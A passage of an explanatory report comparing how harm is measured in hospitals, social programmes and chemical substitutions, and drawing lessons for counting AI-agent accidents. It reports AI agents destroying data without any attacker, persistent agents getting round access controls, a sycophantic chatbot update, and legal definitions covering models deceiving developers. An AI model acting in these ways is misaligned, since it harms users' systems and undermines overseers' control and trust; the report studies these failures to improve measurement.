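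The rise from 3.7% to 23.6% at least partly reflects a change in how harm was counted. *Are We Safer Today?* (Bates, Lee and Mossburg, 2025) explains that the newer study searched electronic records for triggers, which are clues such as a treatment that doctors often give after something has gone wrong. It also counted milder injuries. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* (de Vries, Ramrattan and colleagues, 2008) had found a median rate of 9.2% across eight studies. *Detection of adverse events in older adults undergoing surgery* cites a comparison that shows how much the results depend on the method. Three methods together found 393 adverse events in 795 records. The trigger method found 90% of them, and voluntary staff reports found 1%.

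Repeating the same method gives a fairer comparison. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* found that 25% of Medicare patients were harmed in hospital in October 2018, down from 27% in October 2008. Each sample had fewer than 800 patients, so chance could easily produce a difference that small. Much larger US samples, checked each year for the same 21 kinds of harm, show a clearer improvement. Among heart-attack patients, these harms fell from 218 per 1,000 hospital stays in 2010 to 139 in 2019.

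Progress has been greatest against some specific harms. Bates and colleagues give the example of bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors place in large veins. In 1999 doctors thought these infections were unavoidable. Rates have since fallen by more than 80%, after researchers agreed on a reliable way to count the infections, worked out what caused them and used the findings to write checklists.

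AONL's *Study finds patient safety measures surpass pre-pandemic levels* reports falling death rates at 715 hospitals between 2019 and 2024. An executive of the hospitals' trade association co-wrote the study. Death rates are also a poor measure of safety if error causes few hospital deaths, as Rodwin and colleagues found. ASPE's *Environmental Scan on Targeting Improvements in Patient Safety Through Alternative Payment Models* (2026), prepared for the US health department, concludes that progress in reducing errors has been slow and has sometimes stalled. Care has probably become somewhat safer, but nobody has shown anything close to the halving the Institute demanded.

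### AI accidents have no denominator

Collections of AI accidents are more like voluntary reporting than like the Harvard study. The AI Incident Database depends heavily on news reports, and the registry by Kumar and colleagues lists only events that somebody disclosed. Cyera's 2026 collection, *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, lists 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. Cyera sells software for controlling agents, so it has a commercial reason to find a lot of damage. Its list is most useful for finding first-hand accounts, which journalists can garble, as several did with PocketOS.

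None of these collections has a denominator, the number of jobs that agents did altogether. Without one, a rising count of accidents is ambiguous. The number of reports is the number of tasks, multiplied by the accident rate, multiplied by the share of accidents that get reported. Suppose a database logs 100 accidents one year and 300 the next. Any of these changes would produce the increase:

| | Tasks | Accidents per 10,000 tasks | Share reported | Reports |
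|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 1 | 10% | 100 |
| More use | 30 million | 1 | 10% | 300 |
| More reporting | 10 million | 1 | 30% | 300 |
| More danger | 10 million | 3 | 10% | 300 |
| Safer agents, far more use, less reporting | 120 million | 0.5 | 5% | 300 |

In the last row, agents are twice as safe as in the first year, but reports triple and the number of people harmed rises sixfold, from 1,000 to 6,000. A regulator and a user choosing an agent could therefore reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same data.

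A falling count is no easier to interpret. Journalists may lose interest in deleted databases once they are no longer novel. If people report as few as 1% of accidents, as was the case for voluntary reports in those 795 hospital records, a small change in their willingness to report could affect the count more than a real change in safety.

### What the reporting laws cover

New laws require some AI companies to report accidents. *The Paypers* sets out the deadlines in the two American laws in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the EU's are in the AI Act itself:

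- California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours.
- The EU AI Act has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" since August 2025. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, will have up to 15 days, or 10 if somebody dies. That duty was due to start in August 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk rules, until December 2027 for most systems.

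The laws differ more in what they cover than in how quickly they require a report. California's law focuses on catastrophes. It defines a critical safety incident as, roughly, a death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, a disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes such a disaster more likely. The EU sets a lower threshold, counting serious harm to one person's health or to property as a serious incident. But none of these laws would clearly have required a report about PocketOS, where nobody was hurt and the data was recovered within days.

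Prompt reports of rare disasters are useful because one report can reveal a danger to many other users. Regulators can't calculate an accident rate from them, because the laws don't require companies to report how many tasks their agents carried out. The hospitals reported 5 of 15 events, which suggests that regulators shouldn't assume they are hearing about everything the law covers.

### What an accident rate would need

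A reliable accident rate requires a definition of an accident, and the Harvard reviewers' experience suggests leaving blame out of it. A workable definition would be any action by an agent that destroyed, exposed or wrongly changed something, spent money or hurt somebody, when the user had not agreed to that result. Reviewers would still need to decide in advance how to count some cases. For example, the faulty access check that Lovable's agent wrote appeared in more than 170 apps, which could count as one accident or as more than 170.

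An accident rate per task also depends on which tasks are counted. Renaming a file and moving a company's records each count as one task, but moving the records is much riskier. In the Harvard study, adverse events occurred in 0.6% of newborns' stays and 16.1% of stays for surgery on blood vessels, so a hospital that did a lot of this surgery would have looked dangerous even if its surgeons were excellent. Accident rates for agents would be more informative if companies published them separately for different kinds of work, and for agents that can and cannot delete things.

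Each accident then needs a severity grade. HHS OIG separates temporary harm from harm that prolonged a hospital stay, did permanent damage, required life-saving treatment or killed the patient. A scale for agents could run from a mistake the user can undo in a minute to permanent loss, injury and death. Reviewers should wait a fixed period after the accident before grading it, because PocketOS's loss looked permanent until Railway restored the data.

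To find the accidents, somebody has to look at tasks that nobody complained about. The Harvard method would adapt well. Software could screen the logs for triggers, such as a bulk deletion, the use of a password the user never supplied or an angry message, and people could then review a sample of the flagged tasks. They would also have to review a sample of the rest. Suppose an agent does a million tasks and the screen flags 10,000. Reviewers read 1,000 of those and find 50 accidents, which suggests about 500 among all the flagged tasks. They also read 3,000 of the 990,000 unflagged tasks and find none.

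A published rate of 500 per million could be too low. If 1 in every 1,000 unflagged tasks had gone wrong, reviewers would still have about a 5% chance of finding no accidents in a sample of 3,000. The unflagged tasks could therefore include up to about 990 further accidents, twice as many as the screen found. If reviewers read 30,000 unflagged tasks and found no accidents, that upper limit would fall to about 99. An AI reviewer could read 30,000 logs quickly, but people would have to measure how much it missed. Outsiders can rarely do any of this because the developers and their customers hold the logs, which are full of private information.

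Harm that surfaces late is harder to count. Brennan and colleagues counted injuries by when doctors discovered them, so injuries from earlier care that were discovered during a 1984 hospital stay offset injuries from 1984 that were discovered later. This works if the number of patients is steady, but the use of AI agents is growing fast. If the number of tasks triples every year and a typical fault takes a year to surface, dividing this year's discoveries by this year's tasks would give a third of the true rate.

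AI agents should be easier to study than patients in one respect. Doctors can only guess whether better care would have saved a patient who died. But if engineers still have the same model and a copy of the system it was working on, they can run a job a hundred times with an access token that can delete anything and a hundred times with a restricted one, and compare the damage. They could also give the same jobs to people, who make such mistakes too, since a company needs both error rates to judge whether it would be safer without agents.

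## What happened when well-meant social programmes were tested?

In the 1930s Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician and professor of social ethics, set out to test his belief that a steady adult friend could keep a boy out of crime. Engineers can give an AI agent the same job twice under different conditions, but Cabot could not observe the same childhood both with and without such a friend. He therefore planned to find pairs of similar boys and give a friend to one boy in each pair. The result was the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, the first randomised trial in criminology. It later became the standard example of kindness doing harm, although the evidence of harm is weaker than the study's fame suggests.

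### Five years of friendship

*Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes the trial, for which schools, churches, welfare agencies and the police referred boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class parts of two cities next to Boston. Some of the boys stole or played truant, and the study included a similar number of ordinary boys so that taking part wouldn't mark anyone as a delinquent. Psychologists rated the boys on 142 characteristics and sorted 650 of them into pairs, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counsellor.

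The counsellors visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, advised their parents and sent almost half of them to summer camp. The control boys got no special help. Wartime shortages forced the study to drop 72 pairs in 1942, which left 506 boys. The programme ended in 1945.

At first, the counselling programme seemed to have had no effect. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 1948, 96 of the 325 boys originally assigned a counsellor had appeared in court, against 92 of the 325 controls. By 1956, among the 506 boys who remained in the study, 107 counselled boys and 95 controls had been convicted of a serious crime. Either difference could easily be due to chance. The people running the study still hoped the benefits would appear as the boys grew up.

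The criminologist Joan McCord, who had worked on the 1956 follow-up, traced 98% of the men in the late 1970s, when they were about 47. Her persistence mattered because the men hardest to find may be the ones whose lives went worst. In Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*, her assistant Richard Parente recalls one man's family saying he had died in a car crash in Canada. They had actually disowned him when he went to prison, and Parente eventually interviewed him in a bar in Cambridge.

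Two-thirds of the counselled men who answered McCord's questionnaire said the programme had helped them, and some believed it had kept them out of prison. The records did not support this. Most of the figures below come from *Deviancy training* (Gottfredson, 2010). The last row comes from *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (McCord, 1981) and counts men who were convicted of a serious crime, died before 35, or were diagnosed with alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression.

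| | Counselled | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Had died by 1976 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Had treatment for alcoholism | 7% | 8% |
| Two or more crimes, among men with a record | 78% | 67% |
| White-collar or professional job | 29% | 43% |
| At least one seriously bad outcome | 42% | 32% |

Taken at face value, the last row means one extra ruined or shortened life for every ten boys who got a counsellor. McCord was so surprised that she redid the whole analysis. Her son, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, stopped volunteering as a mentor to a boy.

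### How strong was the evidence of harm?

Sayre-McCord told Freakonomics Radio that the counselled men did significantly worse on all seven measures. The table doesn't support that. Equal proportions of each group had died, and equal numbers had a criminal conviction. McCord also looked at so many outcomes that a few chance differences were to be expected. The much-quoted figures of 78% and 67% compare only the men who had a record, a group not formed by random assignment. Some of the gaps were also small. According to raw counts from McCord's 1978 paper, reprinted in NZ Skeptic, 49 counselled men and 42 controls had committed a serious crime as adults, while 119 counselled men and 126 controls had committed minor crimes.

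The 1942 cut may also have biased the comparison. Gottfredson points out that staff dropped counselled boys who seemed to need little help, along with their matched partners in the control group. The counselled group therefore lost some of its most promising members, while the control group lost boys who had looked similar when they were matched but whom staff did not know to be doing well. Afterwards the control boys had a small advantage on 19 of the 20 characteristics compared, though none of the differences was significant. For instance, 78 of the counselled boys had an absent father, against 58 of the controls.

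McCord proposed several explanations for the harm. The boys might have come to depend on help that then stopped, or learned to see themselves as people who needed it. They might have absorbed middle-class values that clashed with those at home. Or the counsellors might have raised hopes that the boys could not fulfil. Only the last explanation got any support from her questionnaires, in which the counselled men were more likely to say they were unhappy with their jobs and marriages.

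She later came to favour a different explanation, that the summer camps had done the harm. Psychologists call it "deviancy training" when one boy brags about breaking a rule and the others laugh. Boys who went to camp once did no worse than their partners. For boys who went more than once, bad outcomes outnumbered those among their partners by ten to one. But the counsellors chose who went to camp and may have sent the boys they were already worried about, and nobody recorded what the boys said to each other there.

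Gottfredson found some support for the mechanism in after-school programmes. Her team observed children encouraging each other's talk of misbehaviour, mostly during unstructured time, and having more adults around didn't prevent it. *The Longitudinal‐Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending* (Welsh, 2025) still treats the influence of other boys as a supported explanation. This explanation is the most useful for programme designers because it suggests keeping the counsellor and dropping the camp, although the harm it explains may have been small.

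### The same men at ninety

Welsh and colleagues (2019) followed up the men 72 years after the programme ended. By then 446 of the 506 had died, and they found no significant difference between the treated and control groups in how many had died, how early, or from what kind of cause. They concluded that the harm McCord had seen in middle age did not persist.

That conclusion needs some care, because once almost everyone in a study has died, the share who have died reveals little about the programme's effect. It will reach 100% in both groups whatever the programme did. The timing of the deaths is more informative. At any given age, the counselled men died at a rate about 18% higher than the controls, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% lower to 41% higher. Before the age of 40, 18 counselled men and 14 controls had died, which is too few to rule out either a doubling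 of the risk or a large reduction. The results are compatible with either no harm or modest harm.

The study covered only deaths, so McCord's findings on crime, work and mental illness still depend only on her own data. By 2022, Welsh's team had begun a follow-up of crime into old age.

The Cambridge-Somerville study gives good evidence that five years of devoted attention failed to reduce crime, but only suggestive evidence that the attention did damage. A witness from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, therefore overstated the findings in 2007 by citing the study to Congress as evidence that government intervention can do young people more harm than good. Most of the men who replied thought the programme had helped, but three rounds of records showed no sign of it, which casts serious doubt on their judgement.

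### Prison visits that outlived the evidence

The case against "Scared Straight" is much stronger. In the 1970s, men serving life sentences in a New Jersey prison began shouting at visiting teenagers about rape and murder in prison, to frighten them away from crime. *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) describes a 1979 television documentary that followed 17 delinquents who had attended, 16 of whom stayed out of trouble for three months. The film had no comparison group, but more than 30 places around the country copied the programme.

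A 1967 trial had already given reason for concern. Michigan's prison service randomly assigned 60 delinquent boys either to tour a reformatory or to stay away. Of those who toured, 43% offended again, compared with 17% of the others. The service described the trial in a very short, unpublished internal report that hardly discussed this result. Like Hampton's lorcainide trial, it was small, and its alarming result was easy to overlook.

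Petrosino and colleagues found nine randomised or nearly randomised trials of prison visits, covering 946 young people. In the combined results of the seven that reported how many offended again, the odds of offending were about 1.7 times as high for those who went, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.4. If 30 of every 100 teenagers would have offended without a visit, about 42 would offend after one. The New Jersey trial had serious problems with random assignment, and another trial lost track of an unknown number of participants, but leaving both out barely changes the estimate. The trials are old and all American, but none of the nine gives good evidence that the visits work.

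Programmes could be popular with the people involved even when participants did worse than the controls. In an Illinois trial, all the teenagers, parents and teachers surveyed supported the programme, but 17% of the teenagers who took part had further contact with the police, against 12% of the controls. Attitudes were a misleading surrogate outcome for a Californian programme, which improved its participants' scores on all eight measures of attitude although 81% of them were arrested within a year, against 67% of the controls.

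Evidence did little to stop the prison visits. Reviews in 1997 and 2001 concluded that the visits didn't work. In 2003 the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring Chicago's schools to set up a programme that included prison tours, although Illinois had hosted one of the trials with discouraging results. In 2011 the producer of the original film returned with a series, *Beyond Scared Straight*, which became the most-watched show in its channel's history. Visits were cheap, at less than a dollar a head in one state, and they appealed to people who favoured tough measures. Prisoners also saw them as a way to do some good.

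OJJDP's *Justice Department Discourages the Use of "Scared Straight" Programs* reports that officials from the US Justice Department, to which OJJDP belongs, published an article urging people to follow evidence rather than anecdote, and that two of the three states in the series suspended their programmes. Such programmes still remained popular with parents, as Prison Legal News' *Scared Straight Programs Remain Popular Among Parents Despite Warnings* shows.

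The officials recommended mentoring instead, which is close to what Cabot's counsellors provided. But one disappointing trial from the 1940s doesn't show that every later mentoring programme fails, whereas the trials of prison visits produced consistent results across several states and 25 years.

Some programmes help and harm the same people. Gottfredson evaluated one in Charleston, South Carolina, in which specialists tutored and counselled struggling pupils. Among final-year pupils, 76% of those who received this service graduated, against 42% of the controls. The pupils who received it also reported more drug use than the controls. Most teachers in every school thought the programme had improved discipline, but in six of the seven schools, measures of problem behaviour were worse among the pupils who received the service.

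### Mental health lessons for everyone

Cabot looked for boys who seemed to be heading for trouble, whereas many schools now teach mental health skills to whole classes, including children who feel well. Psychologists call these programmes universal. They are appealing because they are cheap, do not single anyone out and teach techniques that therapists use with patients.

In the largest British trial, Kuyken, Ball and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 84 schools to teach mindfulness or continue their usual lessons. A year later, among more than 8,000 pupils in the trial, the mindfulness lessons had not measurably improved wellbeing or reduced the risk of depression. In Australia, Harvey, White and colleagues (2023) tested eight weeks of lessons based on dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people with severe difficulty controlling their emotions. Straight afterwards, pupils who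 took the lessons were more anxious and depressed than those who hadn't. Most of the difference faded within months, but the pupils who took the lessons still reported worse relationships with their parents.

In 2025, Foulkes, Guzman Holst and Andrews reviewed the evidence on universal lessons and doubted that the lessons do enough good to justify assuming they are safe. Foulkes and Andrews had earlier suggested that efforts to raise awareness might backfire if teenagers who learn to watch for symptoms start to see ordinary worry as a disorder, and so avoid whatever causes it. This idea is plausible, but so was the cardiologists' theory, so it needs to be tested directly.

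Defenders reply that these lessons reach children who get no other care, which matters because waiting lists are long and many unhappy children never tell an adult. But wider reach multiplies harm as well as benefit. If a lesson leaves 1 pupil in 100 worse off and helps nobody, teaching it to a million pupils harms 10,000. The defenders' argument would be decisive if trials showed that the neediest children gained, but so far it rests more on hope than on such results. Schools could also use the same hour to tell pupils where to get help, without treating the whole class.

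### Practising with a chatbot

AI help has now been tested in similar ways, and in two of the tests people misjudged what it did for them. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. The pupils practised mathematics with their books and notes, with an ordinary chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, or with a version of that chatbot that gave hints but not answers. Then they all sat an exam without any AI.

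During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only their books, and pupils with the hinting version scored 127% higher. On the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had never had a chatbot, while those who had used the hinting version did about as well. Many users of the ordinary chatbot had simply asked it for answers, so they practised very little mathematics.

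Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did not notice that they had learned less, and those who had used the version that gave hints thought they had done better than they had. A teacher who judged either tool by practice scores or by the pupils' own opinions would have seen reason to adopt it across the school.

The exam came soon after the practice and covered one subject, so the trial can't show how long the damage lasts or whether it occurs in other subjects. The damage depended on design, since hints largely removed it. But the version with hints didn't improve exam results, even though it more than doubled practice scores. The loss matters only where people will need to do the work unaided, as pupils do in exams and as doctors may when a system fails.

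### Developers who felt faster

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested whether AI tools sped up experienced programmers. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut the time by 20%, but they took 19% longer on tasks where they could use it.

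The developers were experts working on familiar code, who had the least to gain from AI. The plausible range was that tasks took 2% to 39% longer. The result is now out of date as a measure of the tools. METR repeated the experiment with newer ones and reported in February 2026 that developers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, although both estimates were compatible with no change. METR suspected that the real gains were larger, because many developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably removed the tasks where it helped most.

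The developers' belief in 2025 remains a useful finding even though the tools have changed. They were skilled people judging their own work on the day they did it, and they got the direction of the tools' effect wrong. By 2026 the same belief was probably right. They were highly confident both times, so an employer couldn't have used their confidence to judge whether the belief was correct.

### What satisfaction can tell us

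Evidence for a claim is useful to the extent that we would expect to see something different if the claim were false. Suppose half of all programmes work, and participants like 90% of those that work and 75% of those that don't. Learning that participants like a programme then raises the chance that it works from 50% to about 55%. These numbers are invented, but unanimous support for prison visits in Illinois suggests that people often approve of help that does nothing for them.

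Participants credit a programme for outcomes that would have happened anyway, much as patients credit an antibiotic for curing a sore throat that would have cleared up by itself. A counselled man in Massachusetts knew that he had stayed out of prison, but he didn't know that the uncounselled man he was matched with had too. He may also have felt ungrateful saying that the counsellor had wasted five years.

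Satisfaction is sometimes good evidence that a treatment worked. A patient knows better than anyone whether a painkiller has stopped the pain. Enjoyment can also be worth having for its own sake. McCord accepted that the counsellors had built real friendships, and a lonely boy benefited from having a friend for five years, even if the friendship made no difference to his police record.

Ratings of AI agents are therefore most reliable for results the user can see immediately, and much less reliable for whether the user is learning, saving time or making better decisions. A company could measure the time saved as METR did, by randomly choosing which tasks the agent may be used for. It would be better to start early, before staff refuse to work without the agent and no comparison group is left.

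## Why did chemicals chosen for safety cause harm decades later?

Chemists chose chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 because these gases were safer than the alternatives, and in the home they were. A school can test a programme by leaving out half its pupils, but nobody could test CFCs this way because there is only one ozone layer and CFCs from every country mixed in the same air.

Early household refrigerators used gases such as sulfur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison a family if they leaked. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, General Motors' Frigidaire division asked the engineer Thomas Midgley in early 1930 for a gas that cooled equally well but was neither toxic nor explosive. Invention & Technology describes how Midgley and the chemist Albert Henne made a series of compounds and tested each one's boiling point, flammability and toxicity. The best of them,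 now known as CFC-12, did well on all three. Midgley demonstrated it to the American Chemical Society that year by breathing some in and blowing out a candle with it.

The first animal test of Midgley's refrigerant could easily have been misleading. According to Salem Press, only one of his bottles of a key ingredient was pure, and he happened to use that one. The others released toxic gases along with the product, so using one of them might have made a good refrigerant seem toxic.

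Visionlearning's *Scientific Research* reports that CFC-12, sold as Freon, had 15% of the refrigerant market by 1938, and that by 1968 people were buying 2.3 billion CFC-powered spray cans a year. The gas was still harmless to the person holding the can, but far more of it was now going into the air, because spray cans release all their gas while refrigerators keep it in a sealed circuit.

### Too stable to break down near the ground

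Many gases released near the ground soon dissolve in rain or react with something else in the lower air. CFCs do neither, because they hardly react with anything. That stability is largely why they don't burn or poison people in a kitchen, but it also lets them drift up over several years into the stratosphere, more than 10 kilometres above the ground. There, strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine, which destroys ozone.

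In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what the chlorine would do next:

1. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
2. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

This turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and leaves the chlorine atom free to react with more ozone. One atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction stops it. According to NOAA, the US government's atmospheric agency, the ozone layer absorbs harmful ultraviolet light, so thinning it leads to more skin cancer and cataracts.

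It is hard to blame Midgley for not foreseeing that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. The basic theory of how sunlight makes ozone was new in 1930, and nobody measured CFCs in outdoor air until the early 1970s. But asking where the contents of billions of spray cans went required no advanced chemistry, and somebody could have asked well before 1974.

Molina and Rowland correctly identified chlorine as a threat to ozone in 1974, but even they didn't predict where it would do the most damage. Their calculations covered only reactions between gases, and they noted that scientists knew almost nothing about how chlorine might react on the surfaces of particles. In 1985 researchers reported a severe and unexpected loss of ozone over Antarctica every spring. According to NOAA (2026), a ring of winds traps very cold air over the continent, clouds form in it, and chlorine reacts on the cloud particles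 in ways that speed up the destruction of ozone.

Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty restricting CFCs, in 1987, thirteen years after the warning. They allowed almost no production after 2010. Some hesitation was reasonable at first, since other alarms about chemicals have proved false, but waiting was a bad approach to CFCs because they stay in the air for so long.

### How much is left after 50 years?

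NOAA's *What emissions from human activities lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?* defines a gas's atmospheric lifetime as the time it takes for about 63% of it to disappear. If the same fraction of the remaining gas disappears each year, the share left after t years is e^(−t/L), where L is the lifetime in years and e is about 2.718.

For a gas with a lifetime of 100 years, the share left after 50 years is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. This falls to 37% after a century and 14% after two. If a factory leaks one tonne of this gas every year for 50 years and then closes, about 39 tonnes are in the air on the day it closes, and about 24 tonnes remain 50 years later.

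CFC-12 has an atmospheric lifetime of 102 years. If all emissions had stopped in 1993, its concentration would have fallen about 23% by 2020. It fell only 2.8%, because some production continued and old refrigerators, foams and stockpiles kept leaking.

Such a slow recovery is hard to see from one year to the next. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, partly because of unusual winds. Judging the treaty by either year alone would be misleading. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research team, estimates in NOAA's announcement that the 2026 hole, which averaged about 25 million square kilometres, could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals had stayed at their 2000 level. NOAA and NASA scientists still expect the ozone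 layer to recover later this century.

### One substitute after another

Manufacturers first replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone much less, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not damage ozone. For some uses they have since moved to hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which break down within days. The table compares one or two gases from each group, using NOAA figures except for the share left, which is calculated with the formula above. Ozone damage is relative to the same mass of CFC-11, and warming over 100 years to the same mass of carbon dioxide.

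| Gas | Lifetime | Left after 50 years | Ozone damage | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 52 years | 38% | 1 | 6,410 |
| CFC-12 | 102 years | 61% | 0.75 | 12,500 |
| HCFC-22 | 12 years | 2% | 0.038 | 1,910 |
| HFC-134a | 14 years | 3% | 0 | 1,470 |
| HFO-1234yf | 12 days | none | 0 | under 1 |

HFC-134a is better than CFC-12 on every measure in the table, though people often describe the switch to HFCs as one mistake replacing another. Per kilogram, HFC-134a causes about an eighth of the warming. It was still a problem because the world was going to use a great deal of it as demand for refrigeration and air conditioning grew.

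The warming from HFCs was also, in the terms used for Merton's work, an unintended consequence that experts could anticipate. The climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan had warned in 1975 that CFCs were powerful greenhouse gases, so there was good reason to check related chemicals. Governments responded in 2016 with the Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol and requires countries to cut production and use in stages. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that this will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

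HFOs have brought two further problems, one of which is what they turn into. The main attraction of HFO-1234yf is its short lifetime, but *EEAP 2022*, an industry summary of UN forecasts, reports the assumption that all of it ends up as trifluoroacetic acid, compared with 7 to 20% of HFC-134a. This acid hardly breaks down in nature, and researchers disagree about whether it will ever build up to harmful levels.

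The other problem is that making HFOs uses ozone-destroying chemicals, some of which leak. The Montreal Protocol lets factories use these chemicals as feedstocks, or ingredients they convert into something else. Its negotiators expected little to escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, explain that the exemption was based on an assumed leak rate of 0.5% and declining use. The typical rate now appears to be 3.6%, and use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Together, these figures put leaks at roughly 19 times what they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5% had escaped. Much of the recent growth in the use of one important feedstock, carbon tetrachloride, comes from making HFOs.

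Reimann and colleagues project that, if nothing changes, chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere outside the polar regions will return to their 1980 level in 2073 instead of 2066. This seven-year delay is harmful, though much less so than letting CFC use grow. A shopper comparing refrigerators wouldn't discover the damage, because it happens at the factory before anyone fills the refrigerator with coolant.

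### Swapping a tested hazard for a relative

Bisphenol A (BPA) is an ingredient of hard, clear plastics and food can linings. Researchers had known since the 1930s that it weakly imitates the hormone oestrogen. Around 2010, Canada and the European Union banned it from baby bottles, and many companies began selling products labelled "BPA-free".

Some of those products contained bisphenol S or bisphenol F, close relatives of BPA that do the same job. The label was accurate, but parents could not tell from it what had replaced the BPA. In *Bisphenol S and F* (2015), Rochester and Bolden reviewed 32 studies, mostly of cells, and concluded that both substitutes act on hormones in much the same way as BPA. On average, bisphenol F imitated oestrogen about as strongly as BPA did, and bisphenol S about a third as strongly.

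This doesn't show that the substitutes did more harm than BPA, or how much harm BPA does at the doses people normally get. Regulators disagree about the latter. In 2023 the EU's food safety agency cut its safe daily intake of BPA by a factor of 20,000, while the US Food and Drug Administration still considers normal exposure from food packaging safe. The EU has since banned BPA from food packaging, along with other bisphenols it classes as hazardous. Regulating chemicals as a group makes it harder for manufacturers to avoid a ban by changing one part of a molecule, at the risk of banning a harmless member of the group.

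The chemists who replaced CFCs with HFCs did better than those who replaced bisphenol A with bisphenol S and F. HFCs contain no chlorine, the part of CFCs that destroyed ozone, but bisphenol S and F keep the part of bisphenol A that fits the body's oestrogen receptors. A substitute is more likely to be safer if its designers know how the original caused harm and remove that mechanism. They still have to look for other harms. HFCs, for example, are potent greenhouse gases.

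### Leaded petrol and the doctors who objected

Midgley was also responsible for leaded petrol. In 1921 he found that tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from "knocking", or burning fuel unevenly. This time he could not claim ignorance of the danger, because doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1924 five workers making the additive at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, and dozens more fell ill.

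At a government conference in 1925, Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and an authority on industrial poisons, argued against putting lead in petrol. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Midgley knew that ethanol also prevented knocking, but his employers couldn't control its supply by patent.

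A government committee examined drivers and garage workers for a few months and found no clear signs of illness. In 1926 it reported no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, but warned that harm might take longer to appear and recommended further study. For the next four decades, most of the research came from scientists paid by the lead and car industries. The United States began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters in new cars. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

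Good evidence that small amounts of lead reduce children's intelligence appeared only in the 1970s. But the doctors of the 1920s knew enough to ask for long, independent studies before millions of people breathed the exhaust, and the companies selling the additive had strong reasons not to hurry those studies. Merton's "imperious immediacy of interest" explains this better than ignorance does.

Someone needed to ask a wider question about CFCs, including where the gas went after it was released. Hamilton and Henderson had already asked the right question about leaded gasoline, but they had no power to delay sales until it was answered. So when an AI product does harm, it matters what warnings its makers had received, because more testing won't help much if they can ignore the results.

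### What carries over to AI

The same property that let CFCs pass safety tests also caused the damage. Something similar may be happening with AI agents that keep trying after an error. Such an agent will probably finish more jobs, so a test that counts finished jobs will favour it, but it may also get round access controls, as the agents tested by Jha and colleagues often did. Their results establish the behaviour, but the claim that developers' own tests encourage it is a plausible inference. The AI case is better in one respect, because researchers could provoke the harm in an experiment, whereas the harm from CFCs became clear only after the ozone layer had thinned.

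A developer could apply this precedent by asking where else a model will use the trait that earned it a good score. For example, persistence is useful when a model works in a disposable practice copy of a system, but much riskier when the model can find a password that gives access to the whole system.

Replacing a faulty model raises the same problem as replacing BPA. Someone who tested Fukui's document reviewers only for missed contradictions would have seen a clear improvement from the oldest Anthropic setting to the newest, but would not have noticed the extra false alarms. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, it restored the previous version, whose faults it knew better than it would have known those of a rushed fix.

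OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly because the model ran on computers the company controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this option. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model responds. Anyone who has downloaded them can run, alter and copy the model. The developer can take down the download and offer a corrected version, but it can't delete copies other people already have or make those people switch.

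An example with invented numbers gives a rough idea of how much more harm a faulty model can do if its developer has published the weights instead of hosting it. Suppose the fault harms 100 people a month and the developer discovers it after three months. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it at once, the fault harms 300 people in total. If the developer has published the weights, and a twentieth of the remaining use stops each month, the fault harms about 1,900 more people after its discovery. That additional harm depends mostly on how quickly people move to something better.

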